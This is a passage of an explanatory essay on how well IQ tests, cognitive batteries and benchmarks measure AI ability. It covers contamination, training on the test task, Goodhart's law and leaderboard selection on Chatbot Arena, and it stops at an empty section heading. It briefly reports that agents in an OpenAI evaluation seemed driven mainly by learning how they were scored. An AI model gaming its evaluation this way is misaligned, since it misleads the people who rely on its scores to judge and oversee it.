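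In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman, apparently unaware of this program, challenged AI researchers to have a computer take a new set of intelligence tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the program had already passed some IQ tests and that its success was evidence against using them on machines. Continuing a sequence is a good IQ test question for people because it depends heavily on the general factor, but a student could program a computer to do it in a few weeks. People read distorted letters without thinking, so this presumably depends very little on the general factor, but at the time websites used it to keep machines out.

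Their explanation is that a test's loading on the general factor depends on the population tested. Psychologists calculate it from how scores vary among people, and scores may not vary in the same way among machines. Someone could even program a machine to get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubted that researchers could calculate loadings for machines at all, because there is no normal population of machines.

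That last point is weaker now than it was in 2012. Hundreds of language models have taken the same tests, and researchers such as Ilić and Gignac have calculated loadings from their scores. But those loadings describe language models from one period, which mostly learned from similar text. They may not apply to a later model trained in a new way, and they don't apply to a program like Sanghi and Dowe's.

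One could instead build an intelligence test from questions that machines still get wrong. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that this would only separate people from current machines, as distorted letters did, and that someone would have to replace the questions every few years. The makers of ARC-AGI have done much the same, though they have better reasons to think their puzzles involve learning.

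### A test designed for any kind of mind

A test based on mathematics might avoid the trouble with IQ tests, if the trouble is that people designed them for people. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built one from ideas like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and reported the results in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). A player moves among three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil move in repeating patterns and leave rewards and penalties, respectively, in the cells they visit. The player has to work out which is which and predict where they will go. A player who moves at random has an expected total of zero.

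Twenty students and staff from a university department each played seven rounds, or 350 moves. So did Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation and updates the estimate after every move. The version for people used neutral symbols to make the test fair, since a skull for Evil would have revealed the answer.

| | Average reward per move | Standard deviation |
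|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |

Chance could easily produce a difference this size, but 20 people are too few to rule out a modest real difference. Both the people and the algorithm earned less when Good and Evil followed more complicated patterns.

The comparison favoured Q-learning in one respect, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of its two main settings on similar games and kept a good one. Even so, they concluded that the test was probably not general enough, because they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. Their formula gave most weight to very simple patterns, and Good and Evil never reacted to what the player did. They suggested giving more weight to situations that involve other agents and to knowledge that builds up over time.

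The experimenters therefore trusted their existing opinion of Q-learning more than their test. This was reasonable, because the algorithm plainly couldn't read or hold a conversation, as every human player could. But the result also means that removing human culture from a test isn't enough to make it a good proxy. The score measured how well a player exploits short repeating patterns, and the experimenters could take the player's other abilities for granted only when the player was human.

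### Potemkin understanding

Large language models are a harder case than Q-learning because they do well on examinations that cover a great deal of human knowledge. A person who passes a well-designed examination in game theory almost certainly understands game theory. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask under what conditions the same inference holds for a model.

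They start from the second reason short tests work, which is that people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Suppose a haiku is any poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people who get this wrong either think the middle line has 8 syllables or accept any three short lines. The table shows which of three poems each person would call a haiku, and adds a model with a different misunderstanding.

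| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about traffic | 5-8-5, about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | no |
| Person: the middle line has 8 syllables | no | no | yes |
| Person: any three short lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Model: three short lines about nature | yes | no | no |

An examiner can test people with the third poem alone, because only people who know the rule reject it. The model also rejects it, but because the poem is about traffic. The model passes the test and then wrongly rejects the second poem.

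Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions that works in this way a keystone. Formally, an interpretation f labels every possible example as correct or incorrect, and f\* is the right one. A set of questions S is a keystone if no other interpretation that people actually hold agrees with f\* on all of S. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f\* on a keystone but differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from the fake villages supposedly built to impress a visiting empress. A keystone is a severe test for people because it rules out every mistake they are likely to make, but it may not rule out a model's mistakes.

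Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of examination questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source, as in Shieber's argument about random questions. But the score doesn't support conclusions about how well the model can use the same knowledge in other ways.

To find out how often this happens, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone, on the grounds that a person who can define a haiku clearly can usually recognise one. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

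- In classification, they judged whether something was an example of the concept. The error score was 0.55 on a scale where guessing gives 1, so they were wrong about 27% of the time.
- In generation, they wrote an example that met certain conditions, and failed 40% of the time.
- In editing, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, and failed 40% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse in which the required words didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers. Failure rates varied between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the time on generation and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

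The main weakness of the study is that it didn't measure how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, and some are convincing. But students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, and many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one. For the biases, experts judged whether real posts from an internet forum showed a given bias, and an ordinary person who knew the definition might often disagree with them. Without failure rates for people, we can't tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to models.

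The researchers anticipated part of this objection and simulated a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better afterwards. But the researchers counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly in a row. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of doing that, so this standard greatly understates partial understanding.

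Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automatic check that needed no human markers. Each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and later graded its own answers. On the same scale, where guessing gives 1, the average error was 0.62. They call this a lower bound because a model may also mark its own wrong answers as correct. In a simpler check, each model produced an example of a concept and later had to say whether it was one. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o contradicted themselves by far the most on this check but had two of the three lowest errors on the first, so the two checks may not measure the same thing.

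The models in the study were available by early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current model misapplies a concept. But the argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates. A model can do well on a human examination and still have misunderstandings that the examiners never thought to check for, because no student has them. The more common such misunderstandings are in a model, the weaker the examination is as a proxy for that model's abilities.

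### Batteries modelled on human abilities

Some researchers prefer a battery of tests, each measuring a different mental ability, to a single test. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one modelled on human abilities in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), and Google DeepMind published a similar cognitive framework in 2026. Unlike a single score, a battery would have exposed Sanghi and Dowe's program at once, because its high scores on number sequences couldn't have made up for having no answer to most other types of question.

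Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a grid of shapes that follows hidden rules. In another test, they search boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any box. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, they sort cards by a rule, such as colour or number, that they have to discover and that changes without warning.

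Different parts of these tests were difficult for people and for models. On the matrices, people averaged about 81% with pictures, but a group of nine people got about 44% right when letters and symbols replaced the shapes. Most models did better with text than with pictures. GPT-5 got 54% of the text puzzles right when it chose from a list of answers and 61% when it wrote its own.

The hard part of the box search for people was remembering which boxes they had opened. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, because they keep nothing between turns, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got the same information in words as well as pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the test still measures the ability to use information,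 though no longer the ability to remember it. That is plausible, but this is no longer the test that psychologists validated, and a low score may now mostly reflect trouble reading a picture.

Some models' scores also varied widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easier picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A psychologist who gives a test once assumes that the person would score about the same next week.

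A battery replaces one large inference with several smaller ones, which is an improvement, but each test is still a proxy, so the objection to single tests still partly applies. A machine's score at finding tokens in boxes matters only if it indicates how well the machine keeps track of information in other work, and the evidence for that connection comes from people. The agreement that Haznitrama and colleagues found with ordinary benchmarks doesn't show that each test predicts performance on the everyday tasks that depend on the ability it is named after.

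Another problem is that psychologists compiled their lists of abilities largely by studying how people differ, so the lists tend to omit abilities that every healthy adult has. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observe that regular IQ tests leave out important elements of intelligence for this reason, and that some of these appear only in tests for young children, animals or people with intellectual disabilities. Neuropsychological tests are better because clinicians use them to find what a patient has lost. But a machine might lack an ability that no patient has ever lost, and no existing test would measure it.

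Dhar and colleagues object to any fixed list of tasks. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot to play handball and badminton because those are the sports on the test. The robot then fails at polo. They would look at a model's average over many tasks and also at how its performance declines as the tasks get harder. Two models with the same average may be very different if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. A person who answers a hard question correctly can usually answer the easier ones, so an examiner can skip them, but a machine has to be tested on the easy questions too.

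Developers can also train models on a published battery. If a company trained a model on thousands of box-searching games, the model's working-memory score would rise, as a person's does on a retest. The higher score wouldn't show whether the model had become better at keeping track of a long contract. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on one task and measure its performance on others.

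## Experiments that train for the test or alter it

Training experiments can show whether abilities that usually occur together still do when a developer works on only one of them. Researchers can also alter a test and see whether the score drops.

### Two small networks for ARC puzzles

The most direct way to train for a test is to build a system that does nothing else. In June 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, released a network with 27 million parameters. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that, after training on about 1,000 examples, the network solved ARC puzzles, Sudokus and mazes that were very hard for language models. A few months later Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the network into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and performed even better. The table compares the two networks with some language models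 of the time.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |

The Tiny Recursive Model stores a draft answer and a set of working notes as numbers. It updates the notes six times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft, and repeats this cycle many times. To get enough training data, Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by swapping colours and rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids. At test time the network attempts all the variants of a puzzle and gives the most common answer.

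ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, tested which parts of the earlier network produced its score. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system at a time. Sapient had credited the network's brain-inspired design, which pairs a slow planning module with a fast working module, but a standard network of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of it. Letting the network revise its draft answer once mattered much more, adding 13 points.

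The network's training data mattered most. Sapient had trained it on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 it would be tested on. When ARC Prize removed the other 560, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from studying the test puzzles' own examples. The network never saw the answers it had to produce, and people study the examples too, so this isn't cheating. But a person picks up the rule by looking at three examples, while the network has to adjust its parameters to them. ARC Prize's run on 100 hidden puzzles took more than nine hours, including the training.

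The score on those hidden puzzles was 32%, below the 41% on the public ones. ARC Prize considers a drop this large to be on the high side of normal variation, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. The drop could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 100 puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. It receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, so it must have learned in training which rule goes with that code. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the right code with a blank or random one, and the model's score fell from 40% to zero. Without the right code, the model has no information about the rule, and a person given the new grid without any examples would presumably do no better. The result shows where the model stores what it has learned about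 each puzzle, and why it would need more training for the next one.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the score dropped to 29% when the network made one attempt instead of voting across 1,000 variants. The network already scored 38% after its first cycle, so the repeated cycles contributed less than the name suggests.

A network design that did well on one kind of puzzle could fail on another. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the design that did best on Sudoku, at 87.4%, solved none of the mazes. None of these networks can read a sentence. DeepSeek R1 could write programs and explain a contract, yet it scored only about a third as high as the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1. Ranking the two by that test would put them in the wrong order for nearly every other task.

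Researchers have kept developing these networks. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) builds one from a different mix of layers, and says the original result challenged the conventional wisdom that reasoning requires massive scale. The result does challenge that view for reasoning about coloured grids, but not for reasoning in general. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) lists about half a dozen other successors, most of which change how the network works towards its answer. Better versions would be a stronger counterexample to the idea that a high ARC score requires broad ability, but they wouldn't tell us much about language models, whose makers train them for many things at once.

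### The same practice for every model

Language models differ in how much practice they have had with the kind of question a test asks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might add question-and-answer pairs to the training text, or choose the text partly by which mixture gives the best benchmark scores. This can raise a model's score even if no test questions leak into the training text.

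They compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To separate practice from sheer scale, they fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy and C is the amount of computing used to train the model. Accuracy stays at the chance level r until log C reaches a threshold c, then rises at a constant rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computing. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

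They then gave every model the same additional training before each test. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also created the gap themselves by giving this training to only some of the older models. The trained models gained an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. As before, the gap disappeared when both groups received the training.

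Another experiment left the models unchanged and varied the form of the questions. In the multiple-choice form, the model sees four answers and picks one. In the other form, the model never sees the list, and its answer is whichever of the four it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. HellaSwag tests common sense, and ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. The table gives the newer models' advantage in percentage points.

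| Test | Likeliest continuation | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without becoming more knowledgeable. Memorised answers should help in both forms, so they wouldn't explain this pattern well.

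The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that the newer models' advantage came from practice, but people acquire most real abilities through practice, and a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may also have learned some mathematics. Equal training would remove the advantage even if the newer models really were better at mathematics because they had studied more of it.

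Their results also suggest that failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. Smaller models had done no better than chance on MMLU, and many researchers thought the necessary ability appeared only above a certain size. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, models scored above chance with about a twentieth of the computing previously needed. Before that training, they probably contained some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it to pick an answer from a list.

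A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), examines whether unequal practice is also why benchmarks disagree about which model is best. The researchers trained each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With this training, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, instead of 76%. After training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variance in scores.

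This helps someone who plans to train a model for a particular job, because almost any benchmark would help identify the best one to start from. It is less useful to someone who wants to use a model as it is. Zhang and colleagues also tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters. Their smallest had 70 million, and with a range that wide, the single factor may largely be size.

### New and reworded questions

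Contamination is a more obvious problem than practice. It occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. This can happen unintentionally, because developers collect much of that data from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions.

One way to check for memorisation is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

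GSM-Symbolic, a paper by Apple researchers from the same year, instead altered existing questions by turning GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed. Another version added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small. Some models subtracted those five, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but both methods remain useful.

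Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for strings of words that also appear in a test, which misses reworded questions. The study *soft contamination* looked for such rewordings in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish that data. The researchers used a program to find the texts closest in meaning to the test problems, then had another language model judge the matches. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The true figure for CodeForces is probably higher, because they searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% from the main stage.

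To see how such copies affect scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the questions in a benchmark, with worked answers written by a stronger model. They then tested it on that half, the other half, and a different benchmark of a similar kind. The table shows three of the results. MuSR consists of long stories that the model has to reason about, such as murder mysteries.

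| Training | Half it practised | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | 66% | 66% | 28% |
| MuSR, reworded copies | 86% | 86% | 29% |
| MBPP, before training | 46% | 46% | 55% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| MBPP, reworded copies | 55% | 54% | 67% |

The model mostly memorised the exact copies of MBPP, since it improved on the exercises it had practised and hardly at all on the others. Training on MuSR taught it something that worked on every MuSR question but didn't help with the detective stories in the related benchmark. Reworded copies of MBPP seem to have improved its programming more widely. This last result is the least certain, because the rise from 55% to 67% is only about two standard errors and was the largest of 15 such comparisons.

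On a third benchmark, made up of logic puzzles, exact copies raised the score on both halves. Reworded copies had almost no effect, and one combination of changes lowered the score by nearly 9 points.

The MuSR result shows a limit of tests like GSM1k. New questions in the same style can reveal that a model has memorised the old ones, but not that it has learned a skill that works only for questions in that style. The leading models scored as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, which was good evidence that they could solve grade-school word problems but much weaker evidence about their reasoning in general.

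A few copies were enough to raise scores. In another experiment, the researchers mixed 500 reworded MuSR questions into 10,000 ordinary training examples, and performance rose by 13 to 19 points on MuSR questions that had no reworded copies in the mixture. They got similar results with two versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Developers can also check for rewordings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench and GSM8K, looking for shared wording, near-copies and similar meaning. This is feasible for a small, specialised set of tasks but would be much harder for the trillions of words a large model learns from. It also wouldn't remove tasks that resemble a benchmark's only in style.

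### Whether mathematics carries over

Mathematics is attractive for training because a computer can check the answers. If practising it also made models better at law and medicine, a mathematics benchmark would be a much better proxy. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined more than 20 models trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved comparably in other areas. Whether the gains carried over seemed to depend on the training method.

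To test this, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
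|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(For reinforcement learning on other reasoning, Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Both methods produced similar gains in mathematics. But imitation halved the model's average score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would have thought the two models were nearly equal.

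Much of the gain in other reasoning came from one of the four benchmarks, on planning, where scores rose from 10.7 to over 65 with either method. The original model had no training in following instructions, so it may have scored so low partly because it didn't answer in the required form. Without that benchmark, the average was 36.6 before training, 37.5 after imitation and 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore still improved scores on programming and science questions, but by about 10 points, compared with 26 in mathematics itself, while imitation hardly improved them.

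Some of the losses may also reflect changes in the format of the model's answers. After imitation training on mathematics, the model's score on a test of recognising made-up answers fell from 35.7 to 2.3. The model probably stopped answering in the way the test expected, since training on mathematics seems unlikely to have destroyed the ability.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation because the model learns from text it wrote itself, so it doesn't have to change much. They found that reinforcement learning mostly altered the use of words like "but" and "so", while imitation also altered many words unrelated to the problem. Their measurements of changes inside the network only partly fit this explanation. When the network was working on mathematics, imitation had changed it about twice as much as reinforcement learning had, but the changes were nearly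 equal on the tasks where the imitation-trained model's scores had collapsed.

This was a controlled experiment on one fairly small model. Companies typically combine both methods and train on many subjects, so we can't infer from this experiment how much mathematics contributed to any current model's abilities.

### Mathematics as a forecast

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that progress in mathematics shows what will soon happen in AI research. He recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and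 the best experts in every field by 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as a video editor. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, has results that a computer can check, so the methods that worked for mathematics should also work for AI research. Once AI can do AI research, it would find better ways of training models, and those would improve models at everything. The argument doesn't use mathematics as a proxy for everything else, since Patel doesn't expect skill at mathematics to transfer to editing.

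Both steps have some support. A laboratory can measure how well a new training method predicts text that the model hasn't seen, without understanding why the method works. New methods have also proved useful for problems very different from those they were developed on. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and developed reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming problems. Huan and colleagues' result with reinforcement learning is modest evidence of the same kind. Patel also cites direct evidence about AI research, including a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

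After OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results in October, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the company had not disclosed the model's design, training or failure rate. The system might be a real step towards AGI, or it might have "no generality whatsoever" and rely on invented practice problems and a program that checks proofs. We can't tell which without knowing what the model trained on, and the same problem arose with GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

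Another objection is that current systems do only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that there is very little evidence that these systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that AI companies want methods that work more than they want new theory. That seems a fair answer about AI research, though it implies that the success doesn't extend to all of mathematics, let alone to other subjects. Mathematics also differs from AI research in that a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing a training method on a large model may require an expensive experiment.

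The most serious objection came from a reader, Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this, and GPT-6 Astra had already done better on it than the median person, yet Patel still considered GPT-6 narrow two months later. That judgement is probably right, but it suggests that a measure can be easy to check and still miss the general ability Patel has in mind.

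*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces two forecasters who accept that AI has advanced quickly but disagree about what will happen next. Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Progress in mathematics alone can't settle whose estimate is closer. It is good evidence about other problems that are well defined and easy to check, but the forecast depends on how much of AI research consists of such problems.

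### When practice builds the ability

Training for a test improves other abilities when the easiest way to do better during training is to learn something that other tasks also need, as with driving lessons. The small ARC networks instead improved by attaching a rule to each puzzle's code, which was easier. Olmo 3 apparently also learned a shortcut for MuSR's stories, though nobody knows exactly what it was.

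Training on varied problems makes such tricks harder to find, and having a model work out its own solutions instead of copying someone else's may also help, but neither rules them out. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever produces correct answers, which on a narrow set of problems could still be a trick. The more a company's training material resembles one benchmark, the weaker its model's score on that benchmark is as evidence of anything else.

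A company can check what kind of improvement its training produced by setting aside a related test that it doesn't train for, and scoring the model on it before and after training. The detective stories served as this test for MuSR. A buyer who sees only the final benchmark score can't tell which kind of improvement occurred, because memorising, learning the style and learning to reason can all raise the score by the same 20 points.

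## How benchmarks are gamed in practice

Companies that sell AI models want high benchmark scores because customers, investors and journalists use them to compare models. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes." For a benchmark, the regularity is that models with high scores also tend to be good at other things, and the pressure comes from developers who work to raise the score.

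Developers can raise a benchmark score by cheating, such as by knowingly training a model on the answers, or without breaking any rules, such as by training it on similar questions. Either method can raise the score as much as real progress would.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together, and calls the most basic one regressional. In its simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest measurement also means picking a favourable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates would be better than average at basketball, but few of them would be the best players. Similarly, the top model on a leaderboard is usually a good model whose score also benefited from luck.

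In the extremal version of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores no longer holds for very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A benchmark can have the same problem if its answer key contains mistakes. Better models score higher until they get every correctly keyed question right, and after that a model can raise its score only by reproducing the mistakes.

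The causal version occurs when someone raises the score in a way that changes what the score depends on. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores on two tests may both rise, but each test will probably predict the other less well than before, because the pupils now differ less in a skill that both tests require. Practice with multiple-choice questions raised newer models' MMLU scores in much the same way, without a matching gain in knowledge.

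In adversarial gaming, others respond to a measure with goals of their own. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a company that knows buyers consult a leaderboard can submit whatever does best there. AI systems may also pursue a score themselves. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by trying to learn how they were being scored.

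Optimizing a proxy can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount. Luck rarely adds more than a few points to a benchmark score, so a model still has to be good to score very high. But leaked answers can add far more, so the highest scorer could be a poor model that has seen the answers.

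### The best of many scores

Suppose that a company has several versions of a model, and that each would get exactly 70% right if it could answer an unlimited number of questions. The company tests each version on a separate random set of 100 questions. A single score then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the company publishes only the best score, that score will on average be as follows:

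| Versions tested | 100 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 77% | 72% |
| 27 | 79% | 73% |

The whole gain over 70% is luck, and it would disappear if the company tested the winner again on new questions. In practice, some versions are better than others. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, about 30% of the winner's lead in a 100-question test is real, since luck has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points and 3² / (3² + 4.6²) is about 0.3. A winner that scored 10 points above the average version would then really be about 3 points better.

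Versions of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. When they all answer the same questions, chance raises or lowers much of their scores together, so picking the best one inflates the result less than picking the best of as many unrelated models. Yang and Chen (2026) estimate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that testing 27 related versions inflates the winner's lead about as much as testing 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

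In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models examined on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the higher model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance, even assuming that nobody had picked the best of several versions. Neighbouring models have the closest scores, so this doesn't mean that the whole ranking is random. But an announcement that a model has taken first place is usually based on its lead over the model in second place.

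Averaging several benchmarks removes less of the random variation in scores when the benchmarks differ in size. Yang and Chen examined an equally weighted average of MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions) for one family of models. GSM8K contributed about 91% of the random variation in the average because a score based on fewer questions is less precise.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

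Yang and Chen used the number 27 because Meta is known to have tested that many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points higher than another should beat it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard and Meta had 27, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. The researchers found no private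 tests by academic laboratories.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With this much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

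Their simulations suggest larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent. One is a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another is a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated versions also differed in quality, so part of the gain came from choosing a version that voters would go on preferring. The ranking was still unfair to companies that had submitted only one version.

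A version that voters prefer isn't necessarily better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, so they had far more opportunity to train this way than most competitors.

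When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score that put the Maverick model in second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement called the version experimental, but the Arena's organisers said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower, and said they would update their policies.

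The organisers rejected much of Singh and colleagues' criticism. They said any company could submit as many models as it liked, and that private tests help developers find the version people prefer. This is a reasonable defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify letting companies withhold scores they don't like. Singh and colleagues proposed that the site publish every result and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

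### Flawed and leaked programming tasks

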